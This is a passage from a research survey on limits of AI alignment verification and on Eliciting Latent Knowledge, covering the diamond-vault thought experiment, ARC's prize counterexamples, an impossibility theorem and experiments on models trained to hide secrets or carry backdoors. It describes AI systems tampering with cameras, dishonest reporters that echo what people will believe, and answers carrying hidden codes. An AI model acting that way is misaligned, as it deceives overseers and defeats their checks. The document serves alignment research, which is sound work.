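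Even a black-box verifier can do better if it knows something about the system. In the threshold example, a single query at x = 0.05 is almost enough. If the output is 1, then θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, the system is misaligned, unless θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal also proves that a sound verifier with n queries must miss a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. But the proof fixes the queries first and then puts the boundary of alignment in the largest gap between them, so it shows that every set of queries misses such a range under some definition of "aligned". A verifier that knows the definition beforehand can choose its queries to suit.

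A Lipschitz bound would help in the same way. Suppose the output must be at least 0.5 for all x between 0 and 1, and the verifier knows that the output never changes faster than x does. If the outputs at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are all at least 0.6, the property holds for the whole range, because every point is within 0.1 of one of these five. Agarwal's second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that, for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same outputs on all of them.

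### The 49 per cent experiment

Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. She then ran the simplest kind of bound propagation, which carries ranges, on ten boxes of increasing size inside this safe region. It certified boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the region but failed on those covering 64 per cent or more. For the full region, it proved only that the output is at least 0.0002. Agarwal presents this as a measure of the gap her second theorem predicts.

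The experiment doesn't test that theorem, because bound propagation uses the weights directly and makes no queries. The 49 per cent figure also isn't a limit on what a sound and fast verifier can do with this network. With two inputs, 32 ReLUs divide the plane into at most 529 regions, so solving at most 529 small linear programs settles the question exactly. Splitting the region into smaller boxes would also tighten the bounds. The network may not have the property at all. It was right on 95 per cent of a grid of test points, and a sound verifier should reject it if it is wrong anywhere in the safe region.

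### What Agarwal considers possible

Agarwal doesn't conclude that verification is pointless. She lists three kinds of guarantee that remain, one for each quality that a developer might give up:

1. Without tractability, exact verifiers can still handle moderate-sized parts, such as embedded controllers and safety-critical classifiers with bounded inputs.
2. Without completeness, fast and sound verifiers can certify a system for a limited set of inputs that represents its expected use. Agarwal thinks that making sure this set matches real use is harder than the verification.
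3. Without soundness, tests can limit the probability of approving a misaligned system.

The second item combines two concessions. A verifier can approve fewer networks, or its guarantees can cover fewer inputs. Only covering fewer inputs weakens the guarantee for a network that passes. The certificates for the six control systems cover every state in their range, but a verifier that reaches no result for many other networks could still have issued them.

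The third item describes how companies evaluate language models today. If a model passes all 4,600 tests drawn at random from its normal use, we can be 99 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 requests. A model that handles a billion requests a day could still fail almost a million times. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that somebody can recognise a failure. The result does not cover an attacker who searches for the rare failures, or a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

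## Counterexamples to proposals for eliciting latent knowledge

Testing an AI helps only if somebody can recognise a failure. When a plan is too complicated for people to follow, they may be unable to tell whether it worked, even though the AI's calculations contain the answer. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a model to report what it knows, not what a person would believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers nine ways of training a model to do this and, for each, describes a case in which it fails. These cases are thought experiments, not theorems. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the research group behind the paper, then offered prizes for better proposals and found counterexamples to most of those too.

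Researchers are still working on the problem. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) train models to hide what they know so that others can test elicitation methods on them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that one class of training strategies fails.

### The vault and the reporter

Suppose an AI has to protect a diamond in a vault full of sensors and remote-controlled equipment. People can watch the room through a camera, but they can't operate the equipment well enough to stop a clever thief. The core of the AI is a predictor, a neural network that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will probably show next. The system runs many possible sequences through the predictor, rates each predicted video as a person would, and carries out the sequence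 with the best rating.

A video can look good because the diamond is safe, or because a fake has replaced it or someone has put a picture in front of the camera. The search picks the plan whose video looks best, so it may pick one that tampers with the camera. More cameras would help, but a capable enough system might find plans that fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues also didn't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than their own AI finds ways around them.

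But the predictor has to take camera tampering into account to predict the footage correctly after it happens. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the reporter answers honestly, people can reject plans that only look good, but it is difficult to train it to do so.

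### Two reporters with the same score

To describe exactly what an honest reporter would do, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the people who train the reporter reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net consists of facts (called nodes), arrows that show which facts depend on which, and the probability of each fact given the facts it depends on.

Suppose a robber is trying to steal the diamond, and a net with three nodes represents what might happen. The first node is that the vault stops him, which has a 1 per cent chance. The second is that the vault's actions tamper with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened, which has a separate 1 per cent chance. Arrows lead from both to the third node, "the diamond looks safe on camera", which is true if either of the others is, so its probability is about 2 per cent. Someone who sees that the diamond looks safe can reason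 backwards, which is called inference, and conclude that each explanation has a probability of about 50 per cent.

The predictor's net may be enormous and may have no node for the diamond. It might instead have one node for each point in space, recording what is there. The human's net has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". An honest reporter searches the predictor's points for the diamond, sets the human's node to match and answers from that node. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

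The bad alternative is called the human simulator. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would infer, and gives that as its answer.

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use only easy questions. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything that happens and spot any tampering. Training rewards the reporter for matching their answers. The direct translator and the human simulator both get every answer right, so the data don't favour either. A stronger AI may later find a way to tamper that people can't see. The direct translator would report it, but the human simulator would answer that the diamond is safe, and the search would again favour plans that fool people.

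If people label even a few cases wrongly, the human simulator does better in training than the direct translator, because it copies their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside. They see several promising ways to reduce labelling errors, and the two reporters would still do equally well with perfect labels.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a test case, which is a way the predictor and the people might reason. The builder says what the reporter should do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. The builder can object that the case is impossible or that training would not produce the bad reporter. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

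A test case can be very unlikely, as long as it isn't contradictory or physically impossible. Christiano explained this approach earlier in *My research methodology*, where he rejects an algorithm once he can tell a single plausible story about how it goes badly wrong. Sometimes the story turns out to be impossible. In one story, an AI predicts the world by simulating it in full physical detail, but Christiano found that a computer can't run such a simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. The problem came back when he changed the story so that the AI simulated only some things in more detail than people do.

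To win a round, the breaker has to argue three things:

1. The model understands the question. It is enough that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
2. Its answer is unambiguously wrong. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off, "the diamond is in the room" is clearly false. It is less clear what to say if someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years.
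3. It knows that the answer is wrong. The best evidence is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, so they rely on human judgement. They think this is good enough for now because the failures they describe are blatant.

The builder's system must also take only slightly more computing to train than the predictor alone, and it must predict about as well. Otherwise people would have a reason to use the predictor without an honest reporter.

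### Better training data

The human simulator does well on easy questions because the labels come from people who saw only the video and the actions. The builder can try to get labels from someone who knows more.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could find a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

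But a reporter could simulate an unusually thorough observer who checks for all one hundred weaknesses. This reporter would be wrong only when the predictor had missed the trick, and the direct translator would be wrong then too, so the two again perform equally well. They give different answers when the AI finds an attack that uses something no human knows, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The direct translator reports the attack, but the simulated observer doesn't know it is possible.

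People could learn about such effects with the help of AI assistants that do experiments and explain the results. There are several proposals for training trustworthy assistants, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. Christiano and colleagues assume that these proposals work perfectly, but object that acquiring knowledge by training a network may take far fewer resources than acquiring it through anything like science. For example, training a model that explains why a protein folds in a certain way could take far more resources than training one that just predicts the shape. If so, people will run out of resources before they understand everything the predictor has learned. A reporter can then simulate the best-informed people that those resources allow, and it will miss any tampering that even they don't understand.

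The builder could respond by using the more efficient method on the human's net. In a strategy called imitative generalization, a computer searches for the change to people's picture of the world that lets them predict best. People adopt the new picture and use it to label the data. This works if the search adds facts about transistors and leaves people's concepts of diamonds and robbers unchanged. But the net that predicts best may have no nodes for diamonds or robbers, and then people who adopt it can't say whether the diamond is in the room.

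Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, meaning that the predictor and the people divide up the world differently. An AI might think in terms of atoms while people think of solid objects, or it might predict society from principles that never mention individuals. They worry most about a messier mismatch, in which parts of the AI's reasoning match no concept that people would recognise. Today's language models already do much that nobody can interpret.

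They don't think an ontology mismatch makes the problem hopeless. If aliens gave us the code of a simulation we were living in, finding ourselves in the code might take much less time than writing it. We might even recognise the right match as soon as we saw it. But the builder has to describe, for any neural net, how people would recognise the match. Without that description, the search may find the human simulator instead.

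### Penalties for complexity and computing time

Since the data may never distinguish the two reporters, the builder can also penalise a reporter based on how it works. Training then minimises the reporter's errors plus this penalty. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, the one with the lower penalty scores better.

Penalising complexity can favour the human simulator over the direct translator. The penalty is a natural choice because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, whereas the translator only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor. But the human's net has a fixed size, and the breaker can make the predictor's net as large as they like. As the two nets become more different, the instructions for translating between them can become longer than a description of the human's whole net.

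Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step. Suppose a predictor models the individual cells of such a world, while its inhabitants see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. The inhabitants name objects that behave in regular ways, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. To report on an object, the direct translator needs the object's exact pattern of cells. If the pattern has a million cells, storing it could take a million bits. The human simulator needs only the rules that people use for the object, such as "moves diagonally", and the length of these rules grows more slowly than the size of the pattern.

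A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The human simulator has to do inference in the human's net to answer even one question. The predictor has already done inference in its own net, so the direct translator may be able to look up the result. However, if the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, an answer may depend on a large share of them, and reading them all takes a long time. If inference in the human's net is easy, it takes a fixed amount of time, so the human simulator is faster whenever the predictor is large enough.

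Inference in the human's net can't always be easy. For instance, a person would need an impossibly long time to work out what an encrypted message says. But a question about the message would be too hard for the direct translator too, so it wouldn't help the builder. The builder needs training questions that are hard for the human simulator and easy for the direct translator, and Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that such questions exist. They say that this counterexample offers much more hope than the earlier ones, and they leave the idea open for further research.

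### A penalty for reading late variables

The predictor computes the predicted video last. The human simulator needs that video, but the direct translator needs only the events that lead up to it. The builder can therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation needed to produce whatever it reads. The penalty also has to cover the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read just the predictor's inputs and redo the rest of the work without being penalized.

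Suppose a robber puts a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, steals the diamond and leaves. Much later the screen rips. The direct translator can answer "stolen" as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has predicted the rip, because the rip affects what a person watching the video would conclude, so the direct translator receives a smaller penalty.

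Now suppose a more careful robber first alters the camera so that it always shows the diamond and leaves no clue. He steals the diamond only if he can do so undetected. The table shows what the predictor does at each stage.

| What the predictor has worked out so far | What happens to the diamond | What a person will believe |
|---|---|---|
| The robber gets to the camera | not yet known | not yet known |
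| He alters it without leaving a clue | not yet known | it is safe |
| He takes the diamond | stolen | it is safe |
| The camera still shows the diamond | stolen | it is safe |

Once the robber has altered the camera, the person will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the robber goes on to take it. A reporter can save computation by answering "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will stay in the room or that a person will believe it has. During training, people understand what happens, so their beliefs are true and this shortcut never gives a wrong answer. If it saves time in any training cases, the penalty favours it. With the careful robber, the reporter then answers "safe" before the predictor has computed the theft.

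This bad reporter differs from the original human simulator because it answers without using the video. The penalty does put the original simulator at a disadvantage, but it also favors a different way of being dishonest.

### Penalties for flexibility and inconsistency

The direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might determine whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would produce nonsense with almost any other predictor. The human simulator reads only the nodes for the video and the actions, so it works with every predictor that represents them the same way. The builder can therefore penalise a reporter for working with many predictors.

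A human simulator can get around this by storing a description of the predictor it is meant to work with. Before each answer, it checks a random part of the predictor against the description and outputs nonsense if they don't match. This makes it work with only one predictor, and the check takes little time. The description would be long for a complicated predictor, but not for a simple one. In the Game of Life, for example, the same three rules describe the behaviour of a hundred cells or a trillion. A predictor like this can have a short description and still be so large that direct translation is complex and slow.

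One difficulty with this case is that a good predictor also needs information about what the world is like at the start, including everything it has learned about human psychology, and that information can't have a very short description. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this saves the strategy, but they say the question is not completely settled.

The last penalty is for answers that are inconsistent across different inputs. In the three-node net above, the vault stops the robber 1 per cent of the time and tampers with the camera 1 per cent of the time. Suppose some of the vault's plans repeatedly access one location in memory. People notice this but don't think it matters, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1 per cent. The predictor has learned that repeated access corrupts nearby memory, so it puts the chance at 49 per cent and predicts that the diamond will look safe about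 half the time.

For these plans, the direct translator reports a 49 per cent chance of tampering and an independent 1 per cent chance that the vault stops the robber. The human simulator starts from the 50 per cent chance that the diamond will look safe and splits it equally between the two explanations, as a person would. It reports a 25 per cent chance of each and almost no chance of both, whereas two independent events with those chances would happen together about 6 per cent of the time. The builder can look for strange correlations like this one and penalise them.

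A bad reporter could start with the human simulator's answers, find the correlations that will look strange, and change some answers to hide them. It would need to know where people's probabilities are wrong. Running the predictor many times to find out would take a lot of computation, but a smaller model might be enough. If the predictor's net is 10¹² times as large as the human's, a net twice the size of the human's might reveal the same mistakes with a tiny fraction of the computation. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give the direct translator a large advantage.

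| Strategy | Bad reporter that it may produce | What the case assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions only | simulates an ordinary observer | the AI later tampers in ways people can't see |
| Operator labels his own tricks | simulates a very thorough observer | some tampering uses facts no human knows |
| AI-assisted science | simulates the best-informed people the budget allows | training finds some facts more cheaply than science |
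| People adopt the best-predicting net | simulates people, who can no longer label everyday facts | the best net has no nodes for familiar things |
| Penalise complexity | human simulator | translating takes a longer description than the human's net |
| Penalise computing time | human simulator | inference in the human's net is easy during training |
| Penalise late variables | answers once it can tell what people will believe | belief is sometimes settled before truth |
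| Penalise working with many predictors | human simulator with a spot check | a huge predictor has a short description |
| Penalise inconsistency | human simulator that edits its answers | a cheap model reveals people's mistakes |

### More sensors and experiments

Other researchers suggested ways to gather more evidence of tampering, and the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* responds to several of them. One proposal is to install extra sensors and show their readings to the people who label the data, without training the predictor on those readings. But a reporter might infer where the sensors are, predict their readings, and simulate a person who sees all the evidence.

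An AI could instead design an experiment to show people that something is wrong. This fails if the tampering is so thorough that no experiment can reveal it, or if the experiment itself does the tampering, because it would then produce alarming results even in a vault where nothing was wrong. Counting steps would distinguish these experiments from honest ones only if revealing old tampering took fewer steps than tampering from scratch, which may not be true. Suppose tampering that took 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo. After 200 steps of tampering, 10 steps are enough to reveal it. After 2,100 steps, revealing it takes 200, which is more than the 110 needed for a small new piece of tampering, so the vault with the worst tampering would look the least suspicious.

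Another proposal is to detect tampering by looking at similar plans. If an AI can tamper with a camera to show a safe diamond, a slightly different plan should make it show something absurd, which anyone would notice. But the AI could begin its plan by installing a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code chosen in advance. Any change to the plan would then prevent the tampering, so no similar plan would reveal it. The Alignment Research Center claims only that such failures are possible and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

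### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited the public to act as builders and offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that survived every counterexample so far. The strategy had to work in a world with all the difficult features at once, including a huge predictor with a short description and tampering that no later action can reveal, unless the entrant could show that some of these features were impossible. An entry could win without solving the whole problem if the breaker had to assume something new to defeat it.

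*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in awards. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports a final total of 197 proposals. ARC awarded $274,000 in total, through 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Most entries explored ideas that ARC had already considered, and ARC was surprised by how much the entries overlapped. About 90 per cent fell into a few families, each with a counterexample.

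Some entrants rewarded reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening. The direct translator distinguishes a safe diamond from a stolen one even when the videos are identical, which the human simulator cannot do. But a bad reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that fit the video. Other entrants tried to detect human simulators by checking whether a reporter helps to predict human behaviour. A simulator with a sufficiently scrambled program would pass this check, because nobody could extract its model of human reasoning. The best entries of these two kinds received honourable mentions.

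The largest group of prizewinning proposals rewarded the reporter for answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its wording, so the better entries limited the possible answers and checked them for consistency. The reporter could still hide the code in its answers about things people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. People also can't check whether tampering has happened in a vault where it is possible. The Alignment Research Center awarded these entries prizes because it considered it a substantial new assumption that the reporter could hide the code this way easily.

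Sam Marks proposed penalising reporters that change their answers abruptly. Suppose a robber takes one second to put a screen in front of the camera, and half as long on each further attempt. The tenth attempt takes about two milliseconds and happens between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The proposal fails if the predictor stores information as sentences, because adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the predictor's state but reverses its meaning, so honest answers have to change abruptly too.

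Several winners limited how much of the predictor the reporter can read. If the reporter chooses what to read, the careful robber is again a problem, because it can take less information to establish what people will believe than what is true. If it has to read fixed places, an honest reporter may not find the answer, since a predictor needn't always store the same kind of fact in the same place. Other entrants compressed the predictor's state so that it could still be used to answer questions but no longer showed what a person would see. The most compact version might describe the world as people would imagine it from the video. ARC isn't sure that anyone could compute this version with a reasonable amount of computation, and it grants that the strategy makes it harder for a bad reporter to succeed.

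Abram Demski proposed a test that changes the predictor's state just enough for the reporter to answer, for instance, that the diamond is gone. The predictor then recomputes everything that depends on the change, and a person judges whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. A bad reporter could pass this test by treating any change in one specific part of the predictor as a coded message about what to pretend, then answering as a person would if they believed the message.

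ARC also considered letting the predictor hand over some of its work to a model of human reasoning. ARC hoped that the model could help only if it got an honest description of the situation. But the predictor could describe an imaginary room with a computer in the corner and have the model work out what that computer would calculate. The predictor would then get useful results from a description that had nothing to do with the vault.

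A final group of winners trained a series of reporters for increasingly capable predictors. Direct translation may be the simplest strategy for a weak predictor, and each later reporter would need only a small update to stay honest. Many machine-learning researchers have a similar hope for AI in general. But a predictor may develop a completely new way of representing the world alongside its old one. In the Game of Life, a predictor that tracks cells might begin to track moving objects as well. Translating the new representation could require a large addition to the reporter, even if the predictor hardly uses that representation yet. Simulating a person might require a smaller addition, so the reporter could translate the old representation honestly and simulate a person for the rest.

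## What the counterexamples prove about eliciting latent knowledge

Each counterexample to an ELK strategy is a coherent story in which training might produce a dishonest reporter. It refutes the claim that the strategy works in every possible case. It doesn't show that the strategy would fail on any existing model, because the predictor in the story may be unlike any real one. Some stories don't even show that training would produce the dishonest reporter. For example, nobody knows whether training only on easy questions would produce the direct translator or the human simulator.

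The failure of every strategy on a list also doesn't rule out strategies that nobody has thought of. Even if all 197 entries in the prize contest had failed in the same imaginary world, a 198th might still work there. Rejecting a strategy over one plausible failure lets the Alignment Research Center (ARC) go through many ideas quickly, but ARC accepts that it may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

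In 2021 Christiano and colleagues saw little reason to think they were "faced with an insurmountable obstacle". They said that a test case would be evidence of one if it defeated every algorithm they could think of and undermined the intuition that eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) ought to be possible. They didn't think anyone had produced a case that cleanly captures a fundamental difficulty. In the Bayes-net cases, for example, it is clear what an honest reporter would do, and the difficulty is in training one. Christiano put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at about 50 per cent.

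### What makes the standard so strict

A solution has to work in the worst case, for any predictor that training might produce, and use little more computation than the predictor alone. Relaxing any of these requirements makes the problem easier.

Christiano and colleagues require a method to work in the worst case because they fear that one that works for human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. If a developer only wants a method that will probably work, a counterexample is not enough to rule it out, and we also need to know how likely the counterexample's assumptions are. Training the reporter on easy questions might then be enough. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that the reporter would also answer hard questions honestly, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on. But a developer who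 relies on this can't easily check it, because nobody has reliable labels for the hard questions.

Several counterexamples no longer apply if the strategy doesn't have to work for every predictor. The complexity penalty, for example, might work for a predictor whose concepts are close to ours. Developers could try to train such a predictor by rewarding it for using concepts people recognise. However, the most accurate predictor may not use those concepts, in which case a competitor who skipped this step would have the better product. It is usually cheaper to leave the predictor alone and spend more on the reporter. If training a reporter costs a tenth as much as training the predictor, doubling the cost of the reporter raises the total by only 9 per cent.

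The counterexample to AI-assisted science depends on computing power being limited. With unlimited computing power, people and their AI assistants might keep doing science until they understood everything the predictor had learned, and could then label the data correctly. People would still need assistants they could trust. A developer willing to accept a weaker system could more easily train an AI to predict what well-informed people would conclude instead of what will happen. Such an AI has little knowledge that people lack, so there is little to elicit, but the developer gives up most of the benefit of a superhuman predictor.

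### When the data cannot decide

A more general argument doesn't depend on any particular story. If two reporters give the same answers to every question that people can check, no amount of data from those questions can tell them apart. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* turns this into a theorem. It defines an honest agent as one that gives the answer it considers most probable, and an evaluation simulator as one that gives the answer the evaluator (the person or system that scores the answers) will consider right.

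Suppose a software engineer trains an agent to say whether pieces of code are correct, and every label the engineer gives in training is right. An agent that always tries to agree with the engineer will then give the same answers in training as one that tries to tell the truth, and will get a perfect score. If the training strategy selects only for a perfect score, it may produce the agent that tries to agree. When that agent later sees code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, it says that the code is correct.

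Wrong labels favour the evaluation simulator, just as they favour the human simulator. The paper proves that if the engineer's mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn, every agent with the best possible score is an evaluation simulator. The proof requires some technical conditions, for example that the agent's answers affect only its score. Random mistakes that nobody can predict are less harmful, because honest answers may still get the best score.

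The theorem about perfect labels assumes that the agent and the people describe the world with the same variables, so it doesn't rely on an ontology mismatch. Even people who shared all of an AI's concepts therefore couldn't be certain of getting an honest agent this way. The result depends mostly on the premise of indifference, which is that, for all the developers know, training may produce any agent with a perfect score. Once we know that some dishonest agent has a perfect score, it follows almost immediately that training may produce a dishonest agent. The theorem rules out only certainty that the agent will be honest, and it doesn't give the probability that training will produce a dishonest one.

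Real training favours some of the rules that fit its data over others. This is why networks trained on correctly labelled pictures of cats and dogs usually learn something close to the intended rule, even though countless other rules fit the same data. It is much less clear whether training also favours honest reporters, and the counterexamples about complexity and computing time give reasons to doubt it.

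Developers can also look inside the model, where the direct translator and the human simulator differ even when they give identical answers. Christiano and colleagues think that using information beyond the model's behaviour seems necessary.

### Supposing that a solution exists

We can also look for an obstacle by assuming the problem is solved and seeing what follows. Suppose an algorithm takes a set of easy cases that people have labelled correctly and returns a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. We can add the new cases to the easy set and run the algorithm again. A combined reporter that answers "yes" whenever either of the two reporters does will also never wrongly answer "yes". If the algorithm can always find another case, the process can stop only when it has covered every case. A limited set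 of everyday examples would then be enough to answer the question in every situation, however strange.

This is hard to believe, because extending a concept to strange situations seems to require knowing what people care about. Imagine an operation that turns a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs all look healthy, but it starves because no food on Earth can sustain it. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. A reporter that classifies "the diamond is in the vault" as true after such a change, but not "the dog is healthy", appears to have learned what we value in diamonds and dogs, although people gave it only answers to factual questions.

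The argument makes the guarantees look implausible, but it doesn't prove that no algorithm could meet them. One reason is that a process can improve forever without covering every case. Suppose a reporter can judge texts of up to 1,000 characters, and each round of improvement lets it ignore one more blank space at the end of a text. Every round adds texts it can judge, but it will never be able to judge a text of 1,001 letters.

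The requirement in the argument is also stricter than ELK's. The algorithm has to find a new case for every easy set, including sets so large that only contentious cases remain, but Christiano and colleagues want correct answers only to unambiguous questions. A reporter could answer "unclear" for the mirrored dog, and the AI could then choose a plan that doesn't mirror the dog.

The process also depends on reporters that never make a mistake. If each new label independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all the labels were right would be 37 per cent for 1,000 labels and less than 0.01 per cent for 10,000.

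I think one point does survive these objections, so to speak, in a weaker form: repeating the process adds no evidence.

The final reporter's answers can be guaranteed only by what follows from the first examples and the algorithm's assumptions. Two possible worlds can have the same correct answers in every easy case but different ones in a hard case. Without further assumptions, a reporter that must never wrongly answer "yes" can't answer "yes" to the hard case in either world. Like the theorem about indifferent training, this argument shows that certainty requires assumptions, but it doesn't settle how reliable a reporter could be with them.

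### Experiments on hidden knowledge

Researchers can train a model to hide something and then test whether others can extract it. In 2023 Mallen, Brumley and colleagues did this with "quirky" language models, which they trained to answer some questions falsely. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. Prompting alone recovered the word, and so did methods that read the model's internal states.

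Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. A second language model, the auditor, tried to guess the secret using various techniques. Prefilling worked best in all three settings. It means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue, which requires no access to the model's internals.

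Some models hide knowledge without experimenters training them to. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies models that censor some of their answers. Asking the same model whether its answer was deceptive detected lies well. Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, were also effective and took less time and compute. Training for general honesty slightly improved Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking but not Qwen3-32B.

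A probe might detect only the type of lie it was trained on. To test for this, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains separate probes for four open-weight models and scores them on up to three other types of lie. Each probe's input is the conversation and, with enough access, the model's internal state at one depth, averaged over the reply and reduced to 256 numbers. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right.

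This definition requires the experimenter to know the right answer. The hard case of ELK involves things no person knows, so success in these experiments is only indirect evidence that elicitation would work in the hard case. Experimenters can imitate that case by keeping some of what they know out of the training labels and using it only for the final test.

A human simulator also differs from a model with a secret, because it never uses the predictor's information about the diamond and so isn't hiding a truth it has found. A probe trained to recognise deliberate deception might therefore detect nothing unusual. The experiments do show that it is often easy to get a fact out of a model despite its denials, at least when the model has learned to hide a fact that people already know.

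### The Alignment Research Center's later work

Access to a model's internals may not be enough to elicit its latent knowledge in the worst case. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which an attacker changes a function so that it behaves differently on one randomly chosen input, called the trigger, and the same almost everywhere else. The paper proves that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently. For decision trees of moderate size, defence is even easier than learning. But for circuits (programs built from logic gates) in general, there is no efficient defence.

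The negative result relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its outputs. Most cryptographers believe this is possible. The theorem is about detecting triggers rather than eliciting knowledge, but a reporter that lies only in rare situations presents a similar problem. Like the NP-hardness of verification, the theorem is a worst-case result. It assumes an attacker scrambles the program on purpose, which ordinary training may not do.

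The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to avoid the problem by watching a network train and recording each new structure as it forms. ARC would use the recorded structure to estimate how often the finished model will cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate. Michael Winer describes the plan in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026).

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains how structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, and detecting it with random tests would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows that the three events are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation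 of its structure that allows estimates at least as good as random testing for the same amount of computing. The explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it.

This plan relaxes the original limit on extra computing. ARC now says that if finding the explanation took as much computing as training the network, doubling the total would be a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

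So far the results are for simple systems. Winer reports an algorithm that estimates the average output of a basic type of neural network more efficiently than random testing, but its accuracy is guaranteed only on average across networks with random weights, not for trained ones. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) reports that black-box methods still did better than methods that use the internals in tests on language models with one to four layers. The part of the programme closest to ELK is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would recognise when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, such as when a camera shows a diamond because someone has tampered with it. Winer writes that nobody has managed to state this idea as a precise conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

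Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and explained his reasons in *Returning to ARC*. He estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will fail before AI is broadly superhuman, and sees ARC's approach as the most promising single backup plan. The approach depends on everything a neural network does having a good explanation, which he considers very likely, and on that explanation being not much harder to find than the network is to train, which he gives less than even odds.

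He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which means finding a way to align AI before its researchers' work becomes obsolete. His earlier 50 per cent was the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible at all, so the lower figure isn't a downgrade.

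## Arguments that alignment is impossible for any method

Each result so far applies to one kind of method, such as inferring preferences from behaviour or training a reporter on questions that people can check. Some writers argue more generally that no method could produce an aligned AI of a given capability.

An argument this broad can easily rule out things that people accept as possible. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that people cannot stay safely in control of a superior intelligence, using a proof about orders that refer to themselves. One such order is "Disobey this order", since anyone who obeys it also disobeys it, and vice versa. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out in their survey that the same proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human being, and even to people's control over themselves. Yet nobody concludes from this that no employee can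 be trusted. It is therefore worth asking whether an argument against aligned AI would also rule out trustworthy people or safe software, and whether it requires an aligned system to be perfect.

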